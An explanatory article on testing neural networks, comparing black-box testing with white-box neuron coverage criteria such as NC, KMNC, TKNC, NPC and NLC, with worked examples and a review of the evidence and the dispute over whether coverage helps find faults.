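# Black-box and white-box testing of neural networks: does looking at the neurons find more faults?

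## What each kind of test can see

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies use them to classify images, detect malware and steer cars, and test them to find wrong outputs before users do. Black-box testing uses only a network's inputs and outputs. White-box testing also measures what happens inside, most often through "coverage", the share of a network's internal behaviour that a set of test inputs (a test suite) has exercised. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first such measure, which counts the neurons that a test suite activates. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether these internal measurements help testers find faults that they would miss with inputs and outputs alone.

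### Layers, neurons and levels of access

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels. LeNet-5 is a small network that takes one of these images and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function replaces negative sums with zero, and a neuron with an activation of zero has no effect on the next layer.

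Pei and colleagues counted 268 neurons in LeNet-5 and 94,059 in ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. In their example of a network that tells cars from faces, the first layers respond to edges and colours, and the last layers combine these into wheels, headlights, noses and eyes. They also warned that a single neuron does not always correspond to one recognisable thing. Describing coverage as the share of a network's "rules" that a test has exercised can therefore be misleading.

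A tester who runs one digit through LeNet-5 can observe more or less of this, depending on access:

| Observation | What the tester gets for one image | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One digit | Black-box |
| Confidence scores | Ten numbers, one per digit | Black-box |
| Activations | 268 numbers, one per neuron | White-box |
| Gradients | For any chosen neuron, 784 numbers, one per pixel | White-box |

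A gradient measures how much a neuron's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients are useful for constructing new tests because they indicate how to alter an input to change the network's response, whereas activations only describe its response to one input.

Papers draw the line between black-box and white-box testing in different places. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access to a model's output probabilities as "grey-box", along with partial views of its activations. Some black-box methods score a set of images without even running the network. The labels matter when comparing results, because a "grey-box" method may use only confidence scores in one paper and a whole layer of activations in another. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need full access, but they base this on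 gradient-based attacks, tools for interpreting a model's internals and further training that brings out hidden capabilities, so a reader could accept their argument and still doubt that coverage finds faults.

### Why code coverage says little

Programmers have long measured the share of their code that a test suite executes, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only for one particular input value. Random testing will almost never try that value, but a coverage report will show that the branch handling it never ran.

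A neural network's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every image. Only the numbers passing through it change from image to image, and those depend on the weights. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks and measured code coverage and neuron coverage. The inputs executed 100% of the Python code every time, but never pushed more than 34% of the neurons above the chosen threshold. In ResNet50 the figure was 0.3%.

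The experiment shows that code coverage can't be used to tell a good test suite from a bad one, because it reaches its maximum almost at once. Neuron coverage has room to rise, but this doesn't mean that it is related to faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that programmers who rely on code coverage assume that inputs exercising the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together. Networks violate this assumption, since a tiny change to an image can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

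### Three uses of internal information

A tester can use activations to score a whole test suite, to guide the generation of new tests, or to flag individual inputs that look risky. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and found coverage used in all three ways.

Managers use scoring to judge whether a network has been tested enough. The tester runs the suite, computes its coverage and compares it with a target or with another suite's coverage.

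Steering works in a loop called fuzzing. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with images that the network already classifies correctly, then changes their brightness, adds fog or rain, or blurs them. The loop uses coverage as feedback on which changes have reached new internal behaviour. Guo and colleagues note that this procedure assumes that exploring more of that behaviour makes finding errors more likely. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) describes neuron coverage as a proxy that does not always match the regions where a network's decision is about to change.

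Flagging applies to one input at a time. "Surprise adequacy", for example, compares an image's activations with those that the training images produced, and a large distance marks the image as unusual. A team with a million unlabelled photographs and money to label a thousand can use this score to choose which ones to label. It can also use the network's confidence scores, which take almost no computation to obtain.

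Success at one of these jobs does not imply success at the others. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties. A suite of only unusual inputs may expose many faults while covering little of the network's ordinary behaviour, so a low coverage score would not make it a bad suite. A score with no natural maximum does not help testers decide when to stop, but it may still be reasonable for a fuzzer to try to increase it.

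### Failures, faults and artificial errors

A failure is a single wrong output, and a fault is an underlying cause of failures. If LeNet-5 labels a sloppily written 4 as a 9, that is one failure. If it does the same with most 4s whose tops are closed, those failures share a fault, so a test suite with two hundred closed 4s will produce many failures but reveal only one fault.

A neural network's failures can't be traced to faulty lines of code, as they usually can in ordinary software, so researchers have to estimate its faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did so by grouping similar failures. Their LeNet-5 network misclassified 1,215 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. They described each of these images, along with 8,055 misclassified training images, by its visual features, its true digit and the digit the network gave. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 85 groups, which the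 researchers treated as 85 faults.

They checked the idea on two other networks by retraining. For each of the ten largest groups, they added 85% of its images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the remaining 15%. One network, which classifies small colour photographs, had got every image in these groups wrong. After retraining, it got 67% of the held-out images right on average, against 28% of the images in other groups. So the failures in a group do have something in common, though the 28% means that the groups are not sharply separated. The LeNet-5 in this experiment was also weak, with an accuracy of about 88%, while Pei and colleagues reached 99% with the same design. Some of those 85 faults may therefore be due only to poor training.

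"Fault" has other meanings in this literature. Kim and colleagues list adversarial examples, inputs that cause wrong predictions, coding errors and badly chosen training settings. A reader of any result has to check which kind of error the experimenters counted:

- A natural input comes from real data, and nobody has altered it to cause an error. The sloppy 4 is a natural input, and the failure it causes is a natural error.
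- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. An attacker might follow the gradient and adjust the pixels of a clear 4 until the label flips to 9, while a person still sees a 4.
- A mutant is a copy of a network with a defect planted on purpose, for instance a copy trained with a badly chosen setting. A test suite "kills" the mutant if it can tell the copy from the original.

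The fogged and darkened images that fuzzers produce fall between natural inputs and adversarial examples, because the changes are deliberate but resemble real conditions.

The result of an experiment on coverage can depend on the kind of error it uses. According to Kim and colleagues, most studies of coverage have tested it only on adversarial examples. Attackers usually make these from the network's gradients, so they may activate its neurons in unusual ways that a sloppily written 4 does not. A coverage criterion that responds to adversarial images may therefore miss natural errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which coverage rose with the number of misclassified inputs when adversarial images were present, but showed no significant relation to that number on natural images.

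Mutants give experimenters a known number of defects to look for, but the results also need careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of an image classifier. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them. A second set, with small adversarial changes that didn't alter the original network's predictions, killed 46. The experiment was meant to test the claim that the altered set must be weaker, and the result refutes it, but a difference of two is too small to show that the altered set is better.

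### Judging correctness without labels

To tell whether a network's output is wrong, a tester needs to know the right answer. People have already labeled the images in the MNIST test set, but a newly generated image or a new photograph may have no label. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes metamorphic testing as a common approach, in which the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For example, making a road photograph slightly darker should not change which way a car turns. Pei and colleagues found a steering network that turned left on the original image but right, into the guardrail, on the darker one.

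Fuzzers rely on a similar idea. Vekariya and colleagues let each altered image keep the label of the original, and count a changed prediction as an error. But a heavy alteration can destroy the content, so that some of these "errors" occur on images no person could classify either. Earlier fuzzers guarded against this by strictly limiting how much the pixels could change. Vekariya and colleagues dropped those limits because such limits would also restrict fog, rain and blur.

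A third approach compares several networks built for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can take the majority's answer as the label. This fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues considered that unlikely because developers build and train most networks independently, but this argument is weaker when the networks have learned from the same data.

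All these substitutes use only inputs and outputs. Activations can help a tester find a suspicious image, but deciding whether the network handled it wrongly still requires information from outside the network.

### Added detection power

Internal information is worth having if it helps testers find more faults than they would without it. Let F(t) be the number of faults a tester finds in time t using only inputs and outputs, and G(t) the number found in the same time using internal information as well. The added detection power is G(t) − F(t), which can be negative because measuring activations takes time that the tester could have spent on more inputs.

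In the experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, fuzzing took about two hours on average with the fastest coverage criterion and more than two days with the slowest, but the results differed only modestly. All 84 of their set-ups used some coverage criterion, so the experiments don't show whether any of the criteria beats fuzzing without coverage.

Much of the evidence is instead a correlation between a test suite's coverage and its failures or faults. Spearman rank correlation ranks the test suites by each measurement and measures how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other, through 0, where neither measurement tends to rise with the other, to +1, where the rankings are identical.

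*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) applied it to five coverage criteria and test sets of 1,000 images with varying shares of adversarial examples. In most cases the correlation was weakly positive, absent or negative. That is a poor result for coverage, but even a strong correlation would not have shown that using coverage finds additional faults.

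The first difficulty is that larger test suites both cover more and find more faults, so coverage and fault detection rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in ordinary software, where the useful comparison is with the same number of tests picked at random. It describes an earlier study of five Java projects that found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and the detection of planted defects. When the experimenters compared only suites of equal size, the correlation fell to between negligible and moderate.

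Fixing the suite size can mislead in the other direction. Chen and colleagues examined a real bug that 23 of 6,068 available tests could reveal. A suite containing a random tenth of the tests has a roughly 9% chance (0.9 to the power of 23) of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites find the bug. With so few misses, the Pearson correlation between a suite's score and its success cannot exceed about 0.56, however good the score is, so a low correlation may reflect an easy bug. Chen and colleagues also object that developers never set out to write a fixed number of tests, but this objection is weaker for neural networks, where a team often has a fixed budget for labels.

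The main difficulty is that the information in a network's activations overlaps with the information in its outputs. Pei and colleagues compared the active neurons of LeNet-5 on pairs of digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 of these in common, and two images of different digits had only 46. Activations therefore carry information about the input, but much of the information this experiment detected is which digit the image shows, which the network's output already gives. For the same reason, a coverage score could track faults quite well and still add nothing for a tester who has the outputs. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much a coverage score improves a prediction of fault detection that already accounts for the test suite's size. For networks, that initial prediction would also have to include the confidence scores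 and the inputs.

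## How neuron coverage is measured

To measure neuron coverage, the tester runs the test suite through the network and records each neuron's activation on each input. Every coverage criterion divides the possible activations into units, and the score is usually the share of units that at least one input has reached. The criteria differ mainly in what counts as a unit.

A tiny example is enough to compute the basic ones by hand. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the test suite has two images, A and B:

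| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the formulas below, N is the number of neurons, here four.

### The five basic criteria

Neuron coverage (NC) uses a threshold t that the tester chooses:

NC = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input) / N

At a threshold of 0.5, the two images cover neurons 1 and 2, and NC is 50%. At 0.25 they also cover neuron 3, and NC is 75%. Pei and colleagues compared neurons to the statements of a program, because each takes the results of earlier ones and passes its own result on. NC is supposed to reveal the neurons that no test has tried out. (Their printed formula has "for all" inputs in place of "at least one", but their procedure keeps a record of every neuron that any input has activated.)

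On some networks, a few inputs are enough to bring NC close to its maximum. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test images gave 100% coverage of LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, because most images activate all its neurons. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images gave close to 100% coverage but did not reveal several kinds of wrong behaviour. The ten inputs Pei and colleagues tried left most neurons uncovered, so how quickly NC rises depends on the network and the threshold.

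Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. Their method first runs the training images through the network and notes the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides the range between these two values into k equal sections:

KMNC = (sections that at least one input reaches) / (k × N)

KMNC measures how much of each neuron's ordinary range a suite has exercised, instead of only whether the suite switched the neuron on. If every neuron in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, neuron 1 reaches one section, neurons 2 and 3 reach two each, and neuron 4 reaches one. KMNC is then 6/16, or 37.5%. Since one input can reach only one section per neuron, the score cannot exceed the number of inputs divided by k. A suite of 100 images can't get above 10% when k is 1,000, however varied the images are.

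Two further criteria count activations outside the training range, which Ma and colleagues call corner cases. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) looks at both ends of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) only at the upper end:

NBC = (neurons that exceed their training maximum on some input + neurons that fall below their training minimum on some input) / (2 × N)

SNAC = (neurons that exceed their training maximum on some input) / N

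Ma and colleagues defined a separate criterion for the upper end because earlier work had suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns. NBC and SNAC are both zero in the example because no activation leaves the range from 0 to 1. If neuron 1 had never gone above 0.85 on the training images, its activation on image A would exceed that limit, and NBC would be 1/8 and SNAC 1/4.

These ranges are less reliable when the training was flawed. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, point out that criteria based on the training data of a well-trained network may miss faults caused by polluted data or incomplete training. For instance, an activation produced by a mislabelled training image counts as ordinary, even if it is part of the fault.

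Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) compares the neurons within each layer:

TKNC = (neurons among the k most active in their layer on at least one input) / N

Neuron 1 is the most active on both images, so TKNC is 1/4 when k is 1. When k is 2, image A adds neuron 3 and image B adds neuron 2, which raises the score to 3/4. TKNC is based on the idea that neurons in the same layer play similar roles, and that the most active ones indicate which of the network's main functions an input uses.

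### Settings and missing labels

Changing the threshold can even reverse which of two test suites has the higher neuron coverage. If A and B are each a suite of one image, both have 50% coverage at a threshold of 0.25. At 0.5, B has 50% and A has 25%, but at 0.85, A has 25% and B has 0%.

The same happens on a real network. Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, and computed each criterion with several settings:

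| Criterion | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| KMNC | 1,000 sections | 70.4% |
| KMNC | 10,000 sections | 39.7% |
| NBC | Training range | 9.1% |
| NBC | Range widened by one standard deviation at each end | 0.3% |
| SNAC | Training maximum | 13.5% |
| SNAC | Maximum raised by one standard deviation | 0.7% |
| TKNC | k = 1 | 62.2% |
| TKNC | k = 3 | 85.1% |

The coverage these images achieve on LeNet-4 can be almost any figure between 0.3% and 85%, depending on how it is measured. Guo and colleagues list dozens of criteria for ordinary feed-forward networks, but only three need no settings: NBC and SNAC in their basic forms, and NLC, which measures how widely activations spread.

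None of the five formulas uses the correct label. Suppose the tester adds an image C with activations (0.85, 0.15, 0.28, 0.0), and the network misclassifies it. C reveals a failure but raises none of the scores above, because A and B already cover every unit that C covers. A correctly classified image that activated neuron 4 would raise NC, so a tester guided by coverage would keep that image and discard C.

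Ma and colleagues tested whether their criteria respond to errors by adding 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary ones. Most scores rose. On LeNet-4, one attack raised KMNC with 10,000 sections from 39.7% to 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. However, adding images can never lower these scores, and they did not test a suite with 10,000 additional ordinary images, so the larger number of images may explain some or all of the rise. The 10,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which alters images as little as possible, did not push any additional neurons above their training maximums in LeNet-4 or LeNet-5, which is harder to reconcile with the conclusion.

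### Combinations of neurons

The basic criteria don't measure how neurons act together. For example, an image of a clown might activate both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron. If other images had already activated each neuron separately, the new combination would not increase NC.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) treats each neuron as on or off and considers every group of t neurons within a layer. A pair has four possible settings: both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on. "Dense" coverage is the share of all settings, across all groups, that the test suite has produced. "Sparse" coverage is the share of groups for which the suite has produced every setting. The four neurons of the example form six pairs with 24 settings. At a threshold of 0.5, images A and B produce nine of these, so dense coverage is 37.5%. Sparse coverage is zero because no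 pair is complete.

Ma and colleagues also proposed counting top-k neuron patterns, the distinct combinations formed by the k most active neurons in each layer. This proved too fine for large networks. In VGG-19, a photograph classifier with about 16,000 neurons, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even with k set to 1, so the score was little more than a count of the images. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *NPC* that a coarse coverage criterion can miss differences in how the network decides, while a fine one requires huge numbers of inputs that differ very little.

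### Paths between layers

Other criteria are based on how a signal passes from one layer to the next. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure for ordinary programs. For example, a program might act if "a > 3 or b = 0" holds and c is not 4. Two tests can make each of the three conditions, and the whole decision, true once and false once. MC/DC requires four tests, because each condition needs a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it.

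In sign-sign coverage, Sun and colleagues' version for networks, a neuron replaces the condition and a neuron in the next layer replaces the decision. Two inputs cover the pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron also switches. Full sign-sign coverage implies full NC at a threshold of zero, since a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs. The reverse does not hold, so sign-sign coverage is stricter.

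Unlike MC/DC, this criterion does not isolate causes, as the paper's worked example shows. Three neurons feed a fourth with weights 2, −7 and 1. On the first input, their activations are 0.4, 0 and 0, which gives the fourth neuron a sum of 0.8. On the second input, they are 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. The first and fourth neurons have both switched off, so the pair counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose rise from 0 to 2 does not count as a switch under the definition. If only the first neuron had changed, the fourth would have had a sum of 0, which the definition still treats as on.

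DeepPath, which Guo and colleagues describe in their survey, extends the idea to longer paths, which contain one neuron from each of several consecutive layers. It counts how many of the possible on-off sequences along these paths the test suite has produced.

Most of those paths may have little to do with the network's decision. Xie and colleagues therefore select the neurons that matter for each input. Their method, neuron path coverage (NPC), works as follows:

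1. Take the score that the network gives to its chosen label and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. The shares in each layer add up to the original score.
2. In each layer, keep the neurons with the largest positive shares until they account for a set fraction of the score. These neurons form the input's "critical decision path".
3. Do this for all training images, sort the paths for each predicted label into a few groups, and merge each group into one typical path.
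4. Compare the path of each test input with the typical paths for its predicted label. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons that the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either.
5. Divide the scale of similarity from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and count how many intervals the suite reaches across all layers and typical paths.

A second version replaces the similarity in step 4 with the distance between activations along the path.

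The selected neurons matter for the decision. In a classifier of small colour photographs, setting the 13.3% of neurons on the paths to zero changed every prediction, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.5% of predictions. This supports the choice of neurons but doesn't show that NPC helps find faults. To test that, Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of a suite of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified ones. Both versions of NPC rose with the number of errors more steadily than the other criteria did. However, each score was rescaled by its own range, so the comparison gives the direction of the changes but not their size, and NC and KMNC also rose on natural errors. NPC also can't distinguish a dog misclassified as a cat from an ordinary cat if the dog follows a typical cat path.

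### Causal links and computing costs

Two neurons can be active together without one influencing the other. Causality-aware coverage tries to count only the connections where one does influence the other. As Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidote or Placebo?*, the method takes a connection from one neuron to another, scales down the contributions of other neurons that tend to vary with the first, recomputes the second, and tests statistically whether the two are still related. The score is the share of connections for which the test suite reveals such a relation. A suite of near-identical images should score low, because the first neuron's influence can be detected only if that neuron varies. In the example, none of neuron 4's connections could count.

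Ren and colleagues also worked out how the computing cost of most criteria grows. Running the network itself costs the same for all of them, so the table leaves it out:

| Criterion | What counts as a unit | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| NC | A neuron | Inputs × neurons |
| NBC, SNAC | An end of a neuron's range | Inputs × neurons, plus one pass over the training data |
| KMNC | A section of a neuron's range | Inputs × neurons × sections, plus one pass over the training data |
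| TKNC | A neuron | Inputs × the work of sorting each layer |
| Combinations | An on-off setting of t neurons | Inputs × groups of t neurons |
| Sign-sign | Two neurons in adjacent layers | Pairs of inputs × neurons squared |
| DeepPath | An on-off sequence along a path | Inputs × paths |
| Causality-aware | A connection | Inputs × pairs of neurons in the chosen layers |

Measuring NC on LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, with 10,000 test images takes about 2.7 million checks. By the same calculation, sign-sign coverage takes about 7 trillion. The number of neuron combinations also grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million on-off settings for pairs and 1.3 billion for groups of three. Causality-aware coverage is manageable because testers can restrict it to a few layers, and Ren and colleagues used three.

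NPC is missing from the table because they did not calculate how much computation it needs. They considered it impractical for many testers because it requires the backward pass of step 1, and they also considered it unsuitable for models that generate text. Xie and colleagues measured its running time on image classifiers and judged the extra time moderate.

### What carries over from code coverage

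Some of the reasoning behind code coverage still applies to neuron coverage. Adding copies of an image already in the test suite doesn't raise any of these scores, just as repeating a test doesn't raise code coverage. A very low score can also be a warning. If most training images activate a neuron and no test image does, the test suite probably lacks something that the training data contain.

The argument that a test cannot reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs is much weaker for neural networks. A neuron below the threshold still affects the output unless its activation is exactly zero. On image A, neuron 3 in the example contributes 0.3 to the next layer whether the threshold is 0.25, which makes it covered, or 0.5, which makes it uncovered. A fault is also unlikely to be confined to one neuron, as a bug can be to one line, because training adjusts all the weights together.

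Code coverage has a natural goal of 100%, apart from code that can never run, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a network. Full NBC would require inputs that push every neuron's output both above its highest value and below its lowest value on the training data. Ma and colleagues expect inputs that resemble the training data to do this only rarely. A test suite that came close to full NBC would probably consist largely of images that the network will never receive in use.

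The most important assumption is that inputs covering the same unit behave alike. Ma and colleagues argue that coverage divides the inputs into regions, so tests spread over many regions should find more kinds of defect than the same number from one region. This works if one or two tests are enough to represent a region. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations are the scores for "4" and "9". It labels an image with activations (0.9, 0.8) as a 4 and one with (0.8, 0.9) as a 9. Both images activate both neurons at a threshold of 0.5 and fall into the top quarter of each neuron's range. If both images show a 4, the network has misclassified the second, but swapping one image for the other changes neither NC nor four-section KMNC.

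TKNC would tell these two images apart, but even a very fine criterion can group together inputs that get different labels. Sun and colleagues discuss an extreme case, safety coverage, which groups inputs together only if they switch exactly the same neurons on and off throughout the network. Within such a group, the kind of network they study computes each label's score with a single linear formula, but the label with the highest score can still differ from one input to another. Sun and colleagues also consider covering all the groups computationally intractable.

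### Testing standards

Safety standards for ordinary software set coverage targets. Ma and colleagues cite the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires tests to execute 100% of the statements in software at its two most critical levels. Aviation guidance uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for its most critical software, according to Sun and colleagues. Statement coverage is a very weak requirement for the code of a neural network, because almost any input runs all of it.

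ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the international guidelines on testing AI-based systems, is a technical report, which ISO uses for information and guidance, so it does not oblige anyone to reach a particular level of neuron coverage. A standard that did set a target would also have to specify the measurement settings. If it required 80% TKNC, the MNIST test set would pass on LeNet-4 with k set to 3 but fail with k set to 1.

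## Coverage from the spread of activations, and the dispute over it

Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang introduced neural coverage (NLC) in 2023. This criterion replaces the thresholds of NC and the sections of KMNC with a measure of how widely a network's activations vary across a test suite. NLC has no settings, so a standard based on it would not have to specify any. Kim and colleagues argue that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion and that Yuan's team validated it using assumptions that don't always hold.

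### How NLC works

Yuan and colleagues started from eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should use the exact value of each activation, account for correlations between neurons, describe how activations are distributed within each layer, and separate the dense regions of that distribution from the sparse ones. It should also be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix calculations on graphics processors, update quickly as new inputs arrive, and need no settings. By their analysis, no earlier criterion meets all eight. For example, NC fails the first because, at a threshold of 0.5, it treats activations of 0.51 and 5 as equal but separates 0.51 from 0.49.

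NLC begins with each neuron's variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For two neurons it uses the covariance, the average product of their distances from their means. This is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

Layer score = (sum of the absolute covariances of all m × m pairs of neurons) / m²

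NLC = sum of all layer scores

In the earlier example of four neurons and two images, image A gave activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, and image B gave 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The covariances are:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.0025 | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.0125 | 0.0625 | −0.0125 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.0025 | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0 |
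| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute values of these numbers add up to 0.1225, and dividing by 16 gives a layer score of about 0.0077. Most of the score comes from neuron 2, which varies the most. Neuron 4 adds nothing because it never varies. If image B had raised neuron 2's activation to 0.9 instead of 0.6, the score would have doubled, but NC at a threshold of 0.5 would have stayed the same.

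### A score that can fall

Coverage of ordinary code is monotonic, which means that adding a test never lowers it, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. It is also order-independent, so the same tests give the same score in any order. The five basic neuron criteria have both properties, because a unit stays covered once an input has reached it.

NLC is computed from averages rather than a count of covered units, so adding an input can lower the score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a single neuron and two inputs with activations of +10 and −10. The mean is zero, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it must reveal at least as many failures, but its score is more than a third lower.

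Adding an input that reveals a failure can also lower NLC. The misclassified image C from the earlier example, with activations of 0.85, 0.15, 0.28 and 0.0, raised none of the basic scores. Adding it to A and B lowers NLC from 0.0077 to 0.0058, because its activation lies between theirs on every neuron that varies.

Yuan and colleagues knew that the score could fall, and proposed counting an input only if it raises NLC. The score then never goes down, but it depends on which inputs come first. With the same four activations, the rule gives:

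| Order of inputs | What the rule does | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | Keeps the first two and discards the others | 100 |
| +10, +5, −10, −5 | Keeps the first three and discards −5 | 72.2 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | Keeps all four | 62.5 |

Under this rule, unlike the basic criteria, duplicate inputs can also raise the score. Activations of 0, +10 and −10 have a variance of 66.7, and adding a second copy of the input that produced +10 raises it to 68.75.

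To find out how much the order matters in practice, Kim and colleagues ran test images through three photograph classifiers in 20 random orders. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest NLC as a share of the highest:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet_V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |
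| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16_BN | 4.22% | 10.42% |

These are the extremes of 20 runs, and most runs were closer together. For VGG16_BN on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only about 1% of the average. The effect still matters when two suites have similar scores. If one suite scored a few per cent higher than another on ImageNet, a team could not tell whether the images or their order had made the difference. The experimenters confirmed that fixing the order makes the result repeatable, but the choice of order remains arbitrary.

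A tester can avoid the problem by calculating NLC on the whole suite at once, without discarding anything. That version doesn't depend on the order of the tests, but its value can fall when tests are added. Ren and colleagues treat the two versions as separate criteria and also found that the increase-only version is sensitive to order.

Kim and colleagues accept that a continuous score could in principle have both properties, for instance if it measured the volume that the activations span. For one neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest activation. In the example, that distance is 20 whatever the order of the inputs, and adding more inputs cannot shrink it. The volume is much harder to compute for a layer of a thousand neurons.

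NLC also has no upper limit, so a team can't express it as a percentage of some goal or use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that coverage of a network is not directly comparable with coverage of code and that developers should simply try to make NLC as high as possible. That advice is more useful for generating tests automatically than for deciding when to stop.

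### What the total hides

Adding up absolute covariances also discards information about how neurons vary together, and capturing that information was one reason to use covariances. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one layer, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two neurons. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 varies independently. The absolute covariances add up to 16 in both layers, so NLC is the same for both. The sum also counts each pair's covariance twice, once in each direction, but each variance only once.

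They suggest using the determinant of the covariance table instead, which measures the volume of the cloud of activations. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and would not make the score monotonic. Another drawback is that the determinant is zero if even one neuron never varies, as in the example with images A and B, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons would therefore score zero on any suite of 1,000 images or fewer.

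A bigger practical problem is how NLC combines layers. In all the networks and datasets that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total score. A test suite could therefore produce much more varied activations in an early layer and hardly change its score.

Some of this imbalance may only reflect the scale of each layer's activations. An engineer could multiply all the activations in one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing the network's outputs. The score of the layer with the larger activations would become 100 times larger, but KMNC would not change, because each neuron's range in training would also grow tenfold.

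A defender of NLC could argue that deep layers deserve more weight because they represent more abstract features, and researchers who must choose a single layer often choose the deepest. Kim and colleagues mention this argument but reply that Yuan's team intended to combine information from all layers. Kim's team recommends reporting a separate score for each layer, but one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so that neither is better overall.

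The imbalance also matters to whether internal information adds anything to black-box testing. The final layer of these classifiers normally gives one number per class, and the network's confidence scores come directly from those numbers. If that layer dominates NLC, about nine-tenths of this white-box score measures variation that a tester could largely observe from the outputs.

### Ranking test suites in advance

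Different criteria use different scales, so an NLC of 0.7 and an NC of 0.5 cannot be compared directly. Yuan and colleagues instead decided in advance which of two suites should score higher, and checked whether each criterion put them in that order. They used the following suites:

| Suite | Contents | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 ordinary images | The reference |
| Small noise suite | Noisy copies of 100 test images, 10,000 in all | Below the large noise suite |
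| Large noise suite | Ten times as many noisy copies of 100 test images | Below the test set |
| Adversarial suites | Altered images that the network gets wrong | Above the test set |
| Harmless suite | 1,000 test images with adversarial changes that don't alter the network's prediction | Above zero but below the test set |

The noise suites were meant to test whether a criterion responds to diversity, and the other altered suites were meant to test whether it responds to faults. The test set scored higher than the harmless suite on NLC but not on the other criteria. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria respond to the unusual patterns that adversarial changes produce, whether or not the changes cause errors. They also reported a significant correlation between NLC and diversity in tasks with both images and text.

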